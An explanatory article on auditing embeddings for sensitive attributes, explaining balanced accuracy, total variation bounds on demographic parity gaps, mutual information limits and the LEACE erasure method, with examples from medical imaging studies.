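# Auditing Learned Representations for Sensitive Attributes: What a Failed Prediction Can Certify

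## What is an audit of a learned representation?

An encoder is a function, today usually a large neural network, that turns data about a person (X) into a fixed-length list of numbers (Z). This list is a representation of the person's data, often called an "embedding" in work on images and text. Organisations store, share and reuse representations in place of the original data because a small model trained on a good representation can often do a job that would otherwise take a large model and a lot of raw data. But Z may still contain facts about the person, such as sex, age or a medical condition, that should not be revealed or affect later decisions. Such a fact is called a sensitive attribute (S), and in most of this literature it takes two values, 0 and 1.

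An audit looks for S in Z by training a model h, the auditor, to predict S from Z and measuring how well h does on new people. Some papers call h an adversary, attacker, critic or probe.

### A hospital that shares embeddings

Suppose a hospital wants outside groups to build a detector for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) from its chest X-rays. It runs each image through an encoder and sends the few hundred numbers that come out, called an embedding, instead of the image itself. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), embeddings take less storage and bandwidth than images and spare the recipient much of the computation. *Generalized Image Embeddings for the MIMIC Chest X-Ray dataset* (Sellergren, Kiraly and colleagues, 2023) is one such release. It provides embeddings of a large set of hospital X-rays to credentialed users of PhysioNet, a repository of medical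 research data.

He and colleagues study a case where the task label (Y) is pneumothorax and S is whether the image shows a chest tube. A tube is evidence of past invasive treatment, which a group building a pneumothorax detector does not need to know about.

In the terms used in *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023), the hospital is the data producer and the outside group is the data consumer. The producer chooses the encoder and releases Z. The consumer trains a downstream classifier g on Z and uses it to make decisions. Once Z is released, the producer has no control over g and may not know what it is for. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) describes two kinds of consumer the producer might worry about. An indifferent consumer wants accurate predictions and pays no attention to who is harmed, while an adversarial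 one sets out to discriminate.

### The audit, step by step

Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) ran one of the simplest versions of the audit in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*. Their data holder releases embeddings of brain scans but keeps the scans, and the sensitive attribute S is the patient's recorded sex.

They first froze each of five public encoders, so that the auditor examined the same Z that a recipient would get. Three of the encoders were trained on brain scans, one on ordinary photographs and one on mixed medical images.

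Then they split the people into a group for training the auditor and a group for testing it. The split has to be by person, not by scan. One of their datasets, OASIS-2, has 150 people with two to five sessions each, and embeddings of the same brain tend to lie close together. For the encoder AnatCL, the nearest other embedding in the dataset came from the same person for 92% of scans. An auditor that could copy the label of that nearest neighbour would get the sex right at least 92% of the time without learning anything general about sex. When no person was in both groups, the auditor's balanced accuracy (defined below; 0.5 is chance) on those embeddings was only 0.677.

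The auditor was a random forest, a vote among many decision trees, trained on pairs (Z, S). A real attacker also needs labelled pairs, but these can be fairly easy to get. If the encoder is public, anyone with labelled scans can run them through it. In the chest-tube case, a hospital in the exchange could use its own patients' records to train a model that detects tubes from Z, then apply it to the other participants' patients.

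The last step is to score the auditor on the held-out people and compare the score with a baseline, usually chance. The score of a predictor of S that uses the raw data X is a useful upper reference, because it gives an idea of how much the encoder removed. If Y is released with Z, or can be recovered from Z, another baseline is how well Y alone predicts S.

| Encoder | Sex, balanced accuracy (OASIS-2) | Sex, balanced accuracy (MIRIAD) | Nearest embedding is the same person (OASIS-2) |
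|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | 0.677 | 0.695 | 92% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | 0.701 | 0.779 | 66% |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | 0.909 | 0.955 | 58% |
| DINO-ViT | 0.789 | 0.872 | 82% |
| SAM-Med3D | 0.863 | 0.885 | 14% |

The table gives the results of Bajar and colleagues on OASIS-2 and a second dataset, MIRIAD. None of these encoders had been trained to predict sex, but a random forest could predict it from every encoder's representations with accuracy well above chance.

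### Scoring the auditor

Plain accuracy, the share of people whose S the auditor gets right, is a bad score when the groups differ in size. If 900 of 1,000 people are in group 0, an auditor that ignores Z and always answers "0" is still 90% accurate. In the chest-tube study, 1,423 of 19,237 X-rays show a tube, so always answering "no tube" is right for 92.6% of them. An auditor that is right for 80% of each group has learned a great deal from Z, yet its accuracy of 80% is below that of the constant guess in both examples.

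Balanced accuracy repairs this by averaging the accuracy on the two groups:

$$BA(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P(h(Z)=0 \mid S=0) + P(h(Z)=1 \mid S=1)\big)$$

Any constant guess now scores ½(1 + 0) = 0.5, whatever the group sizes, and the auditor that is right for 80% of each group scores 0.8. It is often handier to put chance at zero. The advantage does that:

$$Adv(h) = 2\,BA(h) - 1 = P(h(Z)=1 \mid S=1) - P(h(Z)=1 \mid S=0)$$

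An advantage of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. The best result in the table, 0.955, is an advantage of 0.91.

Both scores require the auditor to guess S for each person. Most auditors do this by computing a number that is higher when S = 1 seems more likely, then applying a cutoff. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is computed from the numbers themselves, without a cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with S = 1 gets a higher number than a randomly chosen person with S = 0, with ties counting as half. Again, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

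An audit's conclusion can depend on which score it uses. In *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings*, Zheng, Jacobs and Parekh (2024) trained several predictors of race on embeddings of lung scans, where 94% of the test images came from White patients. Their random forest classified every White patient correctly and every Black and Asian patient incorrectly, so its accuracy averaged over the three groups was 0.333, the same as chance. But its AUROC, averaged the same way, was 0.788, and a simple regression model's was 0.878. Zheng and colleagues reported that their models predicted age and sex accurately "but not race information", while noting that the imbalance had hampered the race results. That fairly describes the labels the forest assigned, but it would be wrong as a description of the embeddings, which contained information about race that was lost when the cutoff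 was applied.

One more measure concerns the consumer's decisions and not the auditor's guesses. The demographic parity gap of a downstream classifier g is the absolute difference between the two groups' rates of positive decisions:

$$\Delta(g) = \big|P(g(Z)=1 \mid S=0) - P(g(Z)=1 \mid S=1)\big|$$

If g sends 30% of one group and 18% of the other for a follow-up scan, the gap is 0.12. The gap is the absolute value of the advantage formula with g in place of h. No g can therefore have a gap larger than the advantage of the best possible auditor, which is why people expect an audit to be informative about decisions.

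### Fairness and privacy

Producers run the same audit for two reasons. The first is fairness, where the producer wants to limit disparity in the decisions that consumers will make with classifiers nobody has built yet. A consumer can cause such disparity without looking at S, because the classifier g can rely on information in Z that is associated with S.

The second is privacy, where the harm is that a recipient finds something out, even if no decision follows. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has tried to define this harm with a "No Inference" criterion in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a version for public consultation. Data meet the criterion if nobody can use them to infer something about an identifiable person that is liable to affect that person's rights or interests and that general knowledge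 or population statistics could not have supplied. In one example, similar to the hospital case above, a hospital sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute. The EDPB holds that whether the data are personal for the institute depends on the institute's own perspective, including the means it is reasonably likely to use. The auditor should therefore be at least as well equipped as the recipient.

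Predicting S covers only part of that criterion, because it doesn't test whether anyone can tie the record to a person. The table shows that an encoder can do well on one and badly on the other. Of the five encoders, AnatCL hid sex best but made scans of the same person easiest to link. SAM-Med3D made them hardest to link, but sex could be predicted from its representations with a score of 0.863.

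### What this audit is not

If the consumer's classifier g already exists, one can measure its demographic parity gap directly by counting decisions in each group. This is the better test for that classifier, but it covers only one g at one cutoff, and the hospital has no g to examine at release.

Membership inference is also a different test, of whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. A recipient of embeddings can predict someone's sex even if the encoder was not trained on that person's scan. This was the case throughout the brain study, where none of the five encoders was trained on the test datasets.

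In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained sets of 200 small classifiers on frozen chest X-ray embeddings, each on a random half of the patients. They measured how well a linear probe could read demographics from the embeddings, how diagnostic errors differed between groups, and how well an attacker could tell training patients from the rest. On CheXpert, one of their two datasets, they tested 72 associations between the strength of a patient's demographic signal and that patient's exposure to membership inference, and all 72 were statistically equivalent to zero. Removing the linearly readable demographics did not change membership leakage, but it narrowed the age gaps in underdiagnosis. Changing the classifier did change leakage. With one encoder's embeddings, the attacker's AUROC was 0.694 against linear classifiers and 0.907 against larger ones of similar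 diagnostic quality. Both used the same embeddings, so an audit of Z for sex or age could not have detected this difference.

### Where the idea came from

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, proposed a division of labour in which an impartial party builds a representation that hides group membership, and vendors then build whatever classifiers they like on top. Their encoder assigned each person probabilistically to a small set of prototypes, and training pushed the two groups towards the same average assignment. In an early audit, they trained one predictor of S on the prototype assignments and another on the raw data. On three datasets, accuracy was much lower with the assignments, and closer to 0.5. They used plain accuracy, for which 0.5 is the right floor only if the groups are the same size. They cautioned that the result "is specific to the method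 of predicting S", a caveat that later users of the method did not always repeat.

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, started from American discrimination law, under which a hiring process can be unlawful because of its effects even if it never uses race. Regulators' rule of thumb is that a group's selection rate should be more than 80% of the favoured group's. The rates of 18% and 30% above would fail, because 18% is only 60% of 30%. In the paper, Alice makes decisions from a dataset and Bob has to vouch for them without seeing her algorithm. Bob tries to predict the protected attribute from the other columns, and if he cannot, the decisions are "fair with respect to Bob". Feldman and colleagues measured his success by the balanced error rate, which is one minus balanced accuracy, and connected it mathematically to the 80% rule. Their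 data were ordinary tables, but audits of learned representations use the same logic and have the same weakness. The certificate is correct on the assumption that Bob has an optimal classifier, and they noted themselves that a better classifier makes a more sensitive detector.

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, moved the auditor inside the training of the encoder. Their loss has three parts:

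$$L = \alpha\, C + \beta\, D + \gamma\, E$$

C is the error in reconstructing X from Z, E is the error in predicting Y from Z, and D measures how well the auditor predicts S. D is the average of S log h(Z) + (1 − S) log(1 − h(Z)), where h(Z) is now the auditor's probability that S = 1, and it rises towards zero as the auditor improves. Training adjusts the encoder to make L small and the auditor to make L large. Each step draws a batch of people and computes their representations and the three parts of the loss. The steps alternate between adjusting the auditor a little with everything else fixed and adjusting the encoder, the reconstruction network and the task-prediction network with the auditor fixed. The loss includes C and E because the encoder could otherwise reduce the auditor to chance by sending everybody to the same point, which would hide S perfectly but make the representation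 useless.

Edwards and Storkey acknowledged that this was a heuristic with no guarantee of convergence, and their pseudocode stops training at a deadline. The encoder gets only a weak training signal if the auditor is too good, and an uninformative one if the auditor is too poor. So they sometimes stopped updating the auditor once its accuracy passed a level such as 90%, and found that this could help. That may be sensible for training, but it limits the predictor whose failure would later count as evidence. Madras and colleagues kept the scheme but changed the auditor's objective to the advantage itself. They warned that a producer whose auditor is too weak will underestimate how unfair an adversarial consumer could be. An encoder trained to defeat one auditor has also not necessarily hidden anything from another. A proper audit therefore freezes the finished encoder and trains a new h.

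### Success and failure are not symmetric

If an auditor predicts S well on people it has never seen, then Z contains information about S. One such predictor is enough to establish this, however crude it is and however it was found. A good score on a small test set could still be luck (MIRIAD has 69 people), and no person should appear in both the training and test sets. Even without these problems, the score is only a lower bound on how well S can be predicted from Z. The 0.677 for AnatCL came from one random forest, and a different auditor might score higher.

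A failure is much harder to interpret. The producer would like to claim that *no* predictor of S from Z does better than chance, but the evidence is only that one predictor, h, did not. S may be absent from Z, or h may have been too simple for the pattern, had too few labelled people to learn it from, or applied a bad cutoff, as the forest did with race. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) gives an example with a very weak auditor, a person looking at a plot. The embeddings showed no clear pattern when projected onto two dimensions and coloured by sensitive attribute, but classifiers trained on the full embeddings could still predict the attributes.

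Every practical auditor is limited in this way. The abstract of a workshop talk, *Fair Universal Representations via Generative Models and Model Auditing Guarantees*, calls such auditors "finite adversaries", meaning models with fixed capacity and limited side information. The talk concerns the conditions under which a finite adversary's failure implies that no stronger adversary could succeed. The conditions the abstract lists involve the size of the auditor's network, the amount of data it has, and the regularity of what is being audited.

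## What would the best possible auditor prove?

Suppose someone knew exactly how likely every representation is in each group and could use any function of Z as an auditor. Nobody is in this position, but no real auditor can beat the score that person would get, and the same score limits the demographic parity gap of every downstream classifier.

An encoder with only three possible outputs, or cells, shows how this works. P₀(z) is the probability that a person in group 0 gets representation z, and P₁(z) is the same probability for group 1.

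| Cell | P₀ | P₁ | Where it is more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | group 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | tie |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | group 1 |

Real encoders output long lists of numbers, so the sums below become integrals over probability densities, but the argument is the same.

### The optimal auditor

Balanced accuracy is a sum over the values of Z:

$$BA(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z \big[P_0(z)\,(1-h(z)) + P_1(z)\,h(z)\big]$$

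If h outputs "0" for some z, that z contributes P₀(z) to the sum, and if h outputs "1", it contributes P₁(z). The choice at each z is independent of the others, so the optimal auditor h* maximizes the sum by outputting "1" when P₁(z) ≥ P₀(z) and "0" otherwise. It therefore predicts the group in which the observed representation is more likely. When the two probabilities are equal, either output gives the same balanced accuracy. In the example, the balanced accuracy of h* is ½(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4) = 0.6.

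This rule doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups, but most trained auditors estimate P(S=1 | Z=z), which does. By Bayes' theorem, P₁(z) ≥ P₀(z) exactly when P(S=1 | Z=z) ≥ P(S=1), so the right cutoff for balanced accuracy is group 1's share of the population, not one half. If group 1 is 10% of the population, someone in cell 3 has an 18% chance of belonging to it, and h* predicts group 1 because 18% is more than 10%. With a cutoff of one half, the same probabilities would lead to a prediction of 0 for everyone and a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

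Madras and colleagues raised a related objection to cross-entropy, the loss Edwards and Storkey used to train their auditor. When the groups differ in size, training on cross-entropy can keep the auditor from finding the largest difference between them. Training on the advantage avoids this because it weights both groups equally.

### Its score is a distance between the groups

The larger of two numbers a and b is (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2. Substituting this into the optimal score gives

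$$BA(h^*) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z \max(P_0(z),P_1(z)) = \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_z \big(P_0(z)+P_1(z)\big) + \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_z |P_0(z)-P_1(z)|$$

Each distribution sums to 1, so the first term on the right is ½. The second is a quarter of the total absolute difference between the groups.

The total variation distance, d_TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, where an event is any set of cells. To make P₁ exceed P₀ by as much as possible, take all the cells where P₁ is larger and no others. Because both distributions sum to 1, group 1's surplus on those cells equals its deficit on the rest. Each is therefore half of the total absolute difference, so d_TV = ½ Σ|P₀(z) − P₁(z)| and

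$$BA(h^*) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{TV}, \qquad Adv(h^*) = d_{TV}$$

In the example, group 1 has a surplus of 0.2 in cell 3 and a deficit of 0.2 in cell 1. The distance is 0.2, which again gives a balanced accuracy of 0.6. If the optimal auditor scores exactly 0.5, the distance is zero, so the two distributions are identical and Z is independent of S. If it scores 1, no representation occurs in both groups.

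### No classifier's gap can be larger

Take any downstream classifier g and suppose first that it gives positive decisions to group 1 more often. Use g itself as an auditor, reading "positive" as "group 1". Its advantage is then exactly its demographic parity gap Δ(g). If g favours group 0 instead, use its negation, 1 − g, whose advantage is again Δ(g). Either way there is an auditor whose advantage equals the gap, and the optimal auditor does at least as well:

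$$\Delta(g) \le Adv(h^*) = d_{TV}$$

Madras and colleagues give this proof. Jovanović and colleagues trace the idea to Feldman and colleagues, who had made the connection for the 80% rule. The bound is tight because a consumer who uses h* as the classifier gets a gap of exactly d_TV.

Three cells allow only eight classifiers, so one can check them all. Accepting only the people in cell 3 gives acceptance rates of 0.2 for group 0 and 0.4 for group 1, a gap of 0.2. Accepting only cell 1 gives rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and reversing either rule also gives a gap of 0.2. The other four classifiers (accept nobody, everybody, only cell 2, or cells 1 and 3) have no gap. The bound limits the difference in rates, not their ratio. Accepting only cell 3 selects group 0 at half the rate of group 1, which would fall far short of the 80% rule.

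Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, write the gap in another way:

$$\Delta(g) = \frac{|Cov(g(Z),S)|}{Var(S)}$$

This follows because the covariance of two binary variables is the difference in rates times P(S=0)P(S=1), which is the variance of S. Var(S) does not depend on g, so training an auditor to maximize its covariance with S is the same as training it to maximize the gap.

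The bound also covers consumers who process Z further before classifying, or who make some decisions at random, because applying the same processing step to two distributions cannot increase the total variation distance between them. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) uses this general rule. A classifier is the extreme case of such a step. *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024) treats the classifier's output as a representation with just two cells, for which the distance between the groups is the classifier's gap.

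But processing can hide a difference. Merging cells 1 and 3 gives both groups the distribution (0.7, 0.3), and the distance falls from 0.2 to zero. An auditor who looked only at the merged version would find nothing, although consumers with the original Z could still produce a gap of 0.2. The auditor therefore has to examine Z itself rather than, for example, the outputs of one classifier. The proof also assumes that the consumer has only Z, so if g uses other information about the person, the audit has to include that information.

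### Equalized odds

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions in both groups, even if the condition being predicted is more common in one. Equalized odds requires equal rates among people with the same task label Y. A pneumothorax detector meets this criterion if it catches the same share of collapsed lungs in both groups and raises false alarms at the same rate. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (Creager, 2023) states both criteria as independence conditions. Demographic parity requires g(Z) to be independent of S, and equalized odds requires g(Z) to be independent of S given Y.

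The proof needs little change. Let d₀ be the total variation distance between the two groups' representations among people with Y = 0, and d₁ the distance among people with Y = 1. Applying the earlier bound once to each set of people gives

$$\Delta_{EO}(g) = \sum_{y=0}^{1}\big|P(g=1 \mid S=0,Y=y) - P(g=1 \mid S=1,Y=y)\big| \le d_0 + d_1$$

The auditor must now see Y as well as Z, because the classifier may favour group 1 among people with one label and group 0 among people with the other. In that case, the auditor built from g has to use g for one label and 1 − g for the other. Madras and colleagues define the equalized odds gap as the sum of two terms, one for each label. Jovanović and colleagues take the average, so their value for the same classifier is half as large.

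Unlike the bound for demographic parity, this one may be impossible for any classifier to reach. The auditor can answer differently for the two labels, but g takes only Z as input, so it must make the same decision for a given representation whatever the label. The cells that produce the largest gap among people with pneumothorax may not produce the largest gap among people without it.

A certificate for demographic parity gives no guarantee of equalized odds. Let S and Z be independent coin flips, and let Y be 1 exactly when they differ. Z alone is useless for predicting S, so d_TV is zero. But anyone who knows both Y and Z can determine S exactly, and the classifier g(Z) = Z has the largest possible gap between groups within each label. *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness* (2020) states that its training method encourages demographic parity but that the same cannot be claimed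 for equalized odds. When an auditor can predict S among people with the same label, He and colleagues call this conditional leakage.

The converse fails too. If Z is a copy of Y, it carries no information about S among people with the same label, but a classifier that uses Z will have a demographic parity gap whenever the condition is more common in one group.

### Attributes with several values

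When S has more than two values, Jovanović and colleagues take the gap to be the largest difference in positive rates between any two groups. The bound is then the largest total variation distance between any two groups, where each distance is computed from those two groups alone. Five groups require ten comparisons. Extra task classes add no comparisons, because the least fair classifier needs only two of them.

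A single auditor that predicts which of many groups a person belongs to can be misleading. Suppose nine of ten groups have identical distributions of Z and the tenth always lands in a cell of its own. The best auditor always identifies the tenth group but does no better than chance among the other nine, so its accuracy averaged over the ten groups is 0.2, which looks close to the chance level of 0.1. But a classifier that rejects everyone in the tenth group's cell and accepts everyone else would have a gap of 1.

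### What an attacker gains over guessing

For privacy, the natural comparison is between guessing a person's S with Z and guessing it without. Without Z, the best guess is the commonest value of S. With Z, the best attacker names the value that is most probable given the representation, and succeeds with probability

$$V = \sum_z P(Z=z)\,\max_s P(S=s \mid Z=z)$$

*Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models* (2026) derives the same formula for an attacker who knows part of a record and wants to infer the rest. It also notes that if job titles predict salaries, no privacy mechanism can prevent someone who knows a person's title from making a good guess at their salary. An attacker's baseline should therefore be the best guess from everything they already know, which may be more accurate than guessing the most common value.

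*A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) rescales the attacker's gain as (V − V₀)/(1 − V₀), where V₀ is the probability of success without the released data. If the two groups in the example are the same size, V is 0.6 and V₀ is 0.5, so the rescaled gain is 0.2. This equals the advantage of h*, as it always does when the groups are the same size.

They can disagree when the groups are unequal in size. If group 1 is 10% of the population, group 0 is still the more probable answer in every cell. The attacker succeeds 90% of the time with or without Z, so the gain is zero. But the release still changes what a recipient should believe. The probability of being in group 1 rises from 10% to 18% for someone in cell 3 and falls to about 6% for someone in cell 1. The total variation distance is still 0.2, and so is the largest possible gap. Even the best possible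 attacker's failure to beat the base rate therefore certifies very little.

Entropy registers these smaller changes. The entropy H(S) measures uncertainty about S before seeing Z, and is 1 bit for two equal groups. The conditional entropy H(S | Z) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference between them is the mutual information,

$$I(Z;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid Z)$$

which is zero exactly when Z and S are independent. In the example it is 0.043 bits with equal groups and 0.016 bits when group 1 is 10% of people.

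An attacker's success puts a floor under the mutual information. *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (2026) uses Fano's inequality for this. If S has k values and an attacker is right with probability L, which is at least 1/k, then

$$H(S \mid Z) \le H_2(1-L) + (1-L)\log(k-1)$$

where H₂(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. For two equal groups and L = 0.6, this puts the mutual information at 0.029 bits or more, and the true value is indeed higher. An attacker at chance gives a floor of zero, which is true of any representation. An auditor's average log loss has the same limitation. It can never be below H(S | Z), and it equals H(S | Z) only if the auditor's probabilities are the true ones. H(S) minus the loss is therefore another floor.

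For some representations, the optimal auditor is too strict a standard to be useful. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) study face recognition, where the stored representation exists to identify someone. If Z determines who the person is, and each person has one recorded sex, then Z also determines sex. H(S | Z) is therefore zero, and the optimal auditor scores 1 however well the encoder disguises the attribute. They instead define leakage as the success of the strongest attacker who trains on some people's representations and predicts the attribute of others. This definition suits the threat of a stolen database of strangers' faces, but it no longer bounds how well every function of Z can predict S.

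### From mutual information to the parity gap

Many methods for training fair encoders try to reduce I(Z;S), on the reasonable view that decisions can't depend much on S if Z contains little information about it. The usual justification is the standard result that g(Z) cannot contain more information about S than Z does. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* that this alone doesn't limit the difference in decision rates, and they proved a limit on that difference in terms of I(Z;S).

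The mutual information is the weighted average of two divergences, each measuring how far one group's distribution is from that of the whole population. A known inequality says that each divergence must be large if the corresponding total absolute difference is large. That difference is in turn a fixed fraction of the difference between the two groups, which is at least as large as any classifier's gap. With π for the share of people in group 1, the result is

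$$I(Z;S) \ge (1-\pi)\,f(\pi\Delta(g)) + \pi\,f((1-\pi)\Delta(g))$$

Here f is an increasing function that is never below half the square of its argument, and I is in natural-log units (1 bit is about 0.69 of them). Since the right-hand side grows with the gap, an upper limit on I also limits Δ(g). Keeping only the squares gives a simpler and slightly weaker version:

$$\Delta(g) \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,I(Z;S)}{\pi(1-\pi)}}$$

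In the three-cell example with equal groups, I is 0.030 in these units. The formula allows a gap of up to 0.49, but the largest real gap is 0.2.

Part of the slack is easy to remove. The last step of the proof bounds Δ(g) by Σ|P₀(z) − P₁(z)|, but the total variation identity shows that Δ(g) is at most half that sum. Using this instead halves the final bound to 0.24.

The rest comes from using mutual information at all. Suppose the groups are equal in size, everyone in group 0 and 99% of group 1 get cell A, and the other 1% of group 1 gets cell B. No classifier can have a gap above 0.01. But cell B reveals its members' group with certainty, which adds enough mutual information that even the corrected formula allows a gap of 0.083, about eight times the true maximum. Those few people are fully exposed even though the average advantage is tiny, which is a problem for any certificate based on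 averages. The bound also weakens when one group is small. With mutual information fixed at 0.03, the corrected limit is 0.24 for equal groups but 0.41 if one group is 10% of the population.

Luo and colleagues found that bounds of this kind are typically too loose to guarantee fairness while keeping the representation useful, so they trained a separate auditor instead. Their guarantee avoids the loose inequality but assumes that the auditor is optimal. Mutual information is attractive because a producer can try to limit it during training without choosing a particular auditor. Gupta and colleagues do this by writing it as I(Z;X) − I(Z;X | S), then bounding the first term from above and the second from below. On a census dataset, the gap fell as the estimated information fell. But as Jovanović and colleagues note, such methods only estimate the mutual information, so they do not produce a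 strict certificate.

### What a certificate has to assume

A real auditor's score gives only a lower bound on d_TV, but the producer needs an upper bound. Deriving an upper bound from the score requires three premises.

- **The auditor is near optimal.** If its true advantage falls short of that of h* by at most ε, then no gap exceeds Adv(h) + ε, but someone has to justify the value of ε. An auditor that can only tell cell 2 from the other two cells scores exactly 0.5 in the example, and its shortfall is the whole 0.2. Luo and colleagues prove their guarantee for an optimal auditor and then approximate it by ordinary gradient-based training, which comes with no such ε.

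- **The sample is informative enough.** Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, define the certificate as the largest discrepancy that any test could find, and then ask whether auditors built from a finite sample can get close to it. With a thousand equally likely cells, each containing people from only one group, the optimal auditor is always right. An auditor with a hundred labelled people has seen at most a tenth of the cells, and if the groups are scattered at random among them it can only guess about the rest.

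- **Deployment resembles the audit.** The recipient must get representations from the same encoder, and the people in each group must have the same distribution of Z as those in the audit. A change in the relative size of the groups does no harm, because d_TV doesn't depend on it. A change within a group can. If group 1 at another hospital has probabilities (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) instead of (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), the distance from group 0 doubles to 0.4, and accepting only cell 3 now produces a gap of 0.4 with the same encoder and the same classifier.

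## Is it enough to defeat a limited class of auditors?

A producer who cannot show that an auditor is near optimal can instead prove that no auditor in a chosen class, such as all linear ones, predicts S better than a constant guess. This is a smaller claim because it does not bound what functions of Z outside the class could do. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, call this property guardedness. Its value depends on whether the people who receive Z use only auditors in that class.

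### Linear auditors and group means

A linear auditor gives each person a score a·Z + b, a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation plus a constant. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear auditor beats the best constant score, under any convex loss, exactly when the two groups have the same mean representation:

$$E[Z \mid S=0] = E[Z \mid S=1]$$

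A loss is convex if the loss at an average of scores is never more than the average of their losses. Squared error and the log loss that logistic regression minimizes are convex, but the number of wrong guesses is not.

Equal group means are enough to defeat any linear auditor when the loss is convex. Because of convexity, the auditor's average loss on a group is at least the loss it would have if everyone in the group got the group's average score. For a linear auditor, that average is the score of the group's mean representation. Both groups have the same mean representation, so they have the same average score, and the auditor does no better than it would by giving everyone that score.

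Conversely, if the group means differ in some coordinate of Z, a linear auditor can beat the best constant guess. When logistic regression starts from that guess and puts a small weight on the coordinate, the log loss changes at a rate proportional to the covariance between the coordinate and S. This covariance is P(S=0)P(S=1) times the difference between the group means, so it is nonzero, and a small weight of the right sign lowers the loss.

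### LEACE

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit (plus a constant shift) that equalizes the group means with the smallest mean squared change to Z. It has three steps:

1. Whiten the representations. Subtract the overall mean, then rotate and rescale so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated.
2. Find the direction that is correlated with S and remove each person's component along it. A binary S has at most one such direction.
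3. Undo the whitening.

In one formula, with W for the whitening matrix, W⁺ for its inverse (or pseudoinverse) and P for the projection onto the direction correlated with S, the edited representation is

$$r(z) = z - W^{+} P\, W\,(z - E[Z])$$

Deleting the direction in which the group means differ, without whitening, can change the representation more than necessary. Belrose and colleagues give an example in which Z consists of two numbers. The first, A, is −1 or 1 at random. The second is A + S, where S is also coded as −1 or 1 and is independent of A. Only the second number has different means in the two groups. Setting it to zero removes S completely, with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces it with A, which is available from the first number. This also removes S completely, with a mean squared change of 1.

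Fitting LEACE requires people whose S is known, but applying it to new people does not, so a hospital that has labelled only some of its records can still apply it to the rest. Because the means and covariances come from a sample, the guarantee holds on the data used for fitting but, as He and colleagues point out, not necessarily on other data. On the fitting data, a logistic regression trained to optimality gives everyone the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5 by construction. A producer who reports that figure has checked only that the eraser was computed correctly, not whether it works on new people.

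Belrose and colleagues tried LEACE on embeddings of short biographies, with gender as S and profession as Y. Logistic regression could no longer predict gender, while accuracy on profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Within each profession, they also compared how often the classifier was correct for women and for men. The typical difference fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the profession classifier on the edited embeddings, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the difference rose to 0.158. The refitted figure matters more for a release because consumers train their own classifiers. The difference can return because equal group means don't limit differences between women and men with the same profession.

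### A disc inside a ring

Suppose Z is a point in the plane. Group 0 is spread evenly over a disc of radius 1, and group 1 over a ring between radii 2 and 3 with the same centre. Both groups have their mean at the centre, so Z is linearly guarded and LEACE would leave it unchanged. But the groups do not overlap, so the total variation distance between them is 1, the largest possible.

| Auditor | Balanced accuracy |
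|---|---|
| Logistic regression, trained to optimality | 0.50 |
| Straight cut: answer "1" if Z₁ > 1 | 0.68 |
| Distance from the centre: answer "1" beyond 1.5 | 1.00 |

The auditor that measures distance is always right. It needs no special skill or computing power, and a small neural network could learn to do the same from examples.

The middle row is more surprising, because a straight cut is a linear rule. The cut correctly picks out 37% of the ring and wrongly picks out nobody in the disc, which is about the best any straight cut can do. This is consistent with the theorem because balanced accuracy is based on error counts, which are not a convex loss. But an ordinary linear probe would still miss the difference between the groups. Logistic regression fits a constant, and even the AUROC of Z₁ is 0.5, because the ring extends as far to the left of the disc as to the right.

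A downstream classifier that accepts people with Z₁ > 1 therefore has a demographic parity gap of 0.37, even though the classifier is linear and Z is linearly guarded. Belrose and colleagues list "statistical parity" among the properties equivalent to equal means, but they define it as equal average scores in the two groups. Groups with equal average scores can have very different shares of people above a cutoff.

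### What carries over to downstream classifiers

Ravfogel and colleagues studied this gap between auditors and consumers for log-linear models, which turn linear scores into probabilities as logistic regression does. They note that an auditor can be accurate even when its log loss is high. If the groups are equal in size, an auditor that always gives the true answer a probability just above one half is always right, but its log loss is almost the same as if it gave every answer a probability of one half.

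They therefore also define guardedness by accuracy. If the groups are equal in size and no log-linear auditor gains more than ε in accuracy over guessing, then a linear classifier with two outputs has a gap of at most 4ε. Their gap adds the difference in positive decisions to the difference in negative ones, so Δ(g) ≤ 2ε. In the disc and ring example, ε is about 0.18, and the straight cut roughly reaches this bound.

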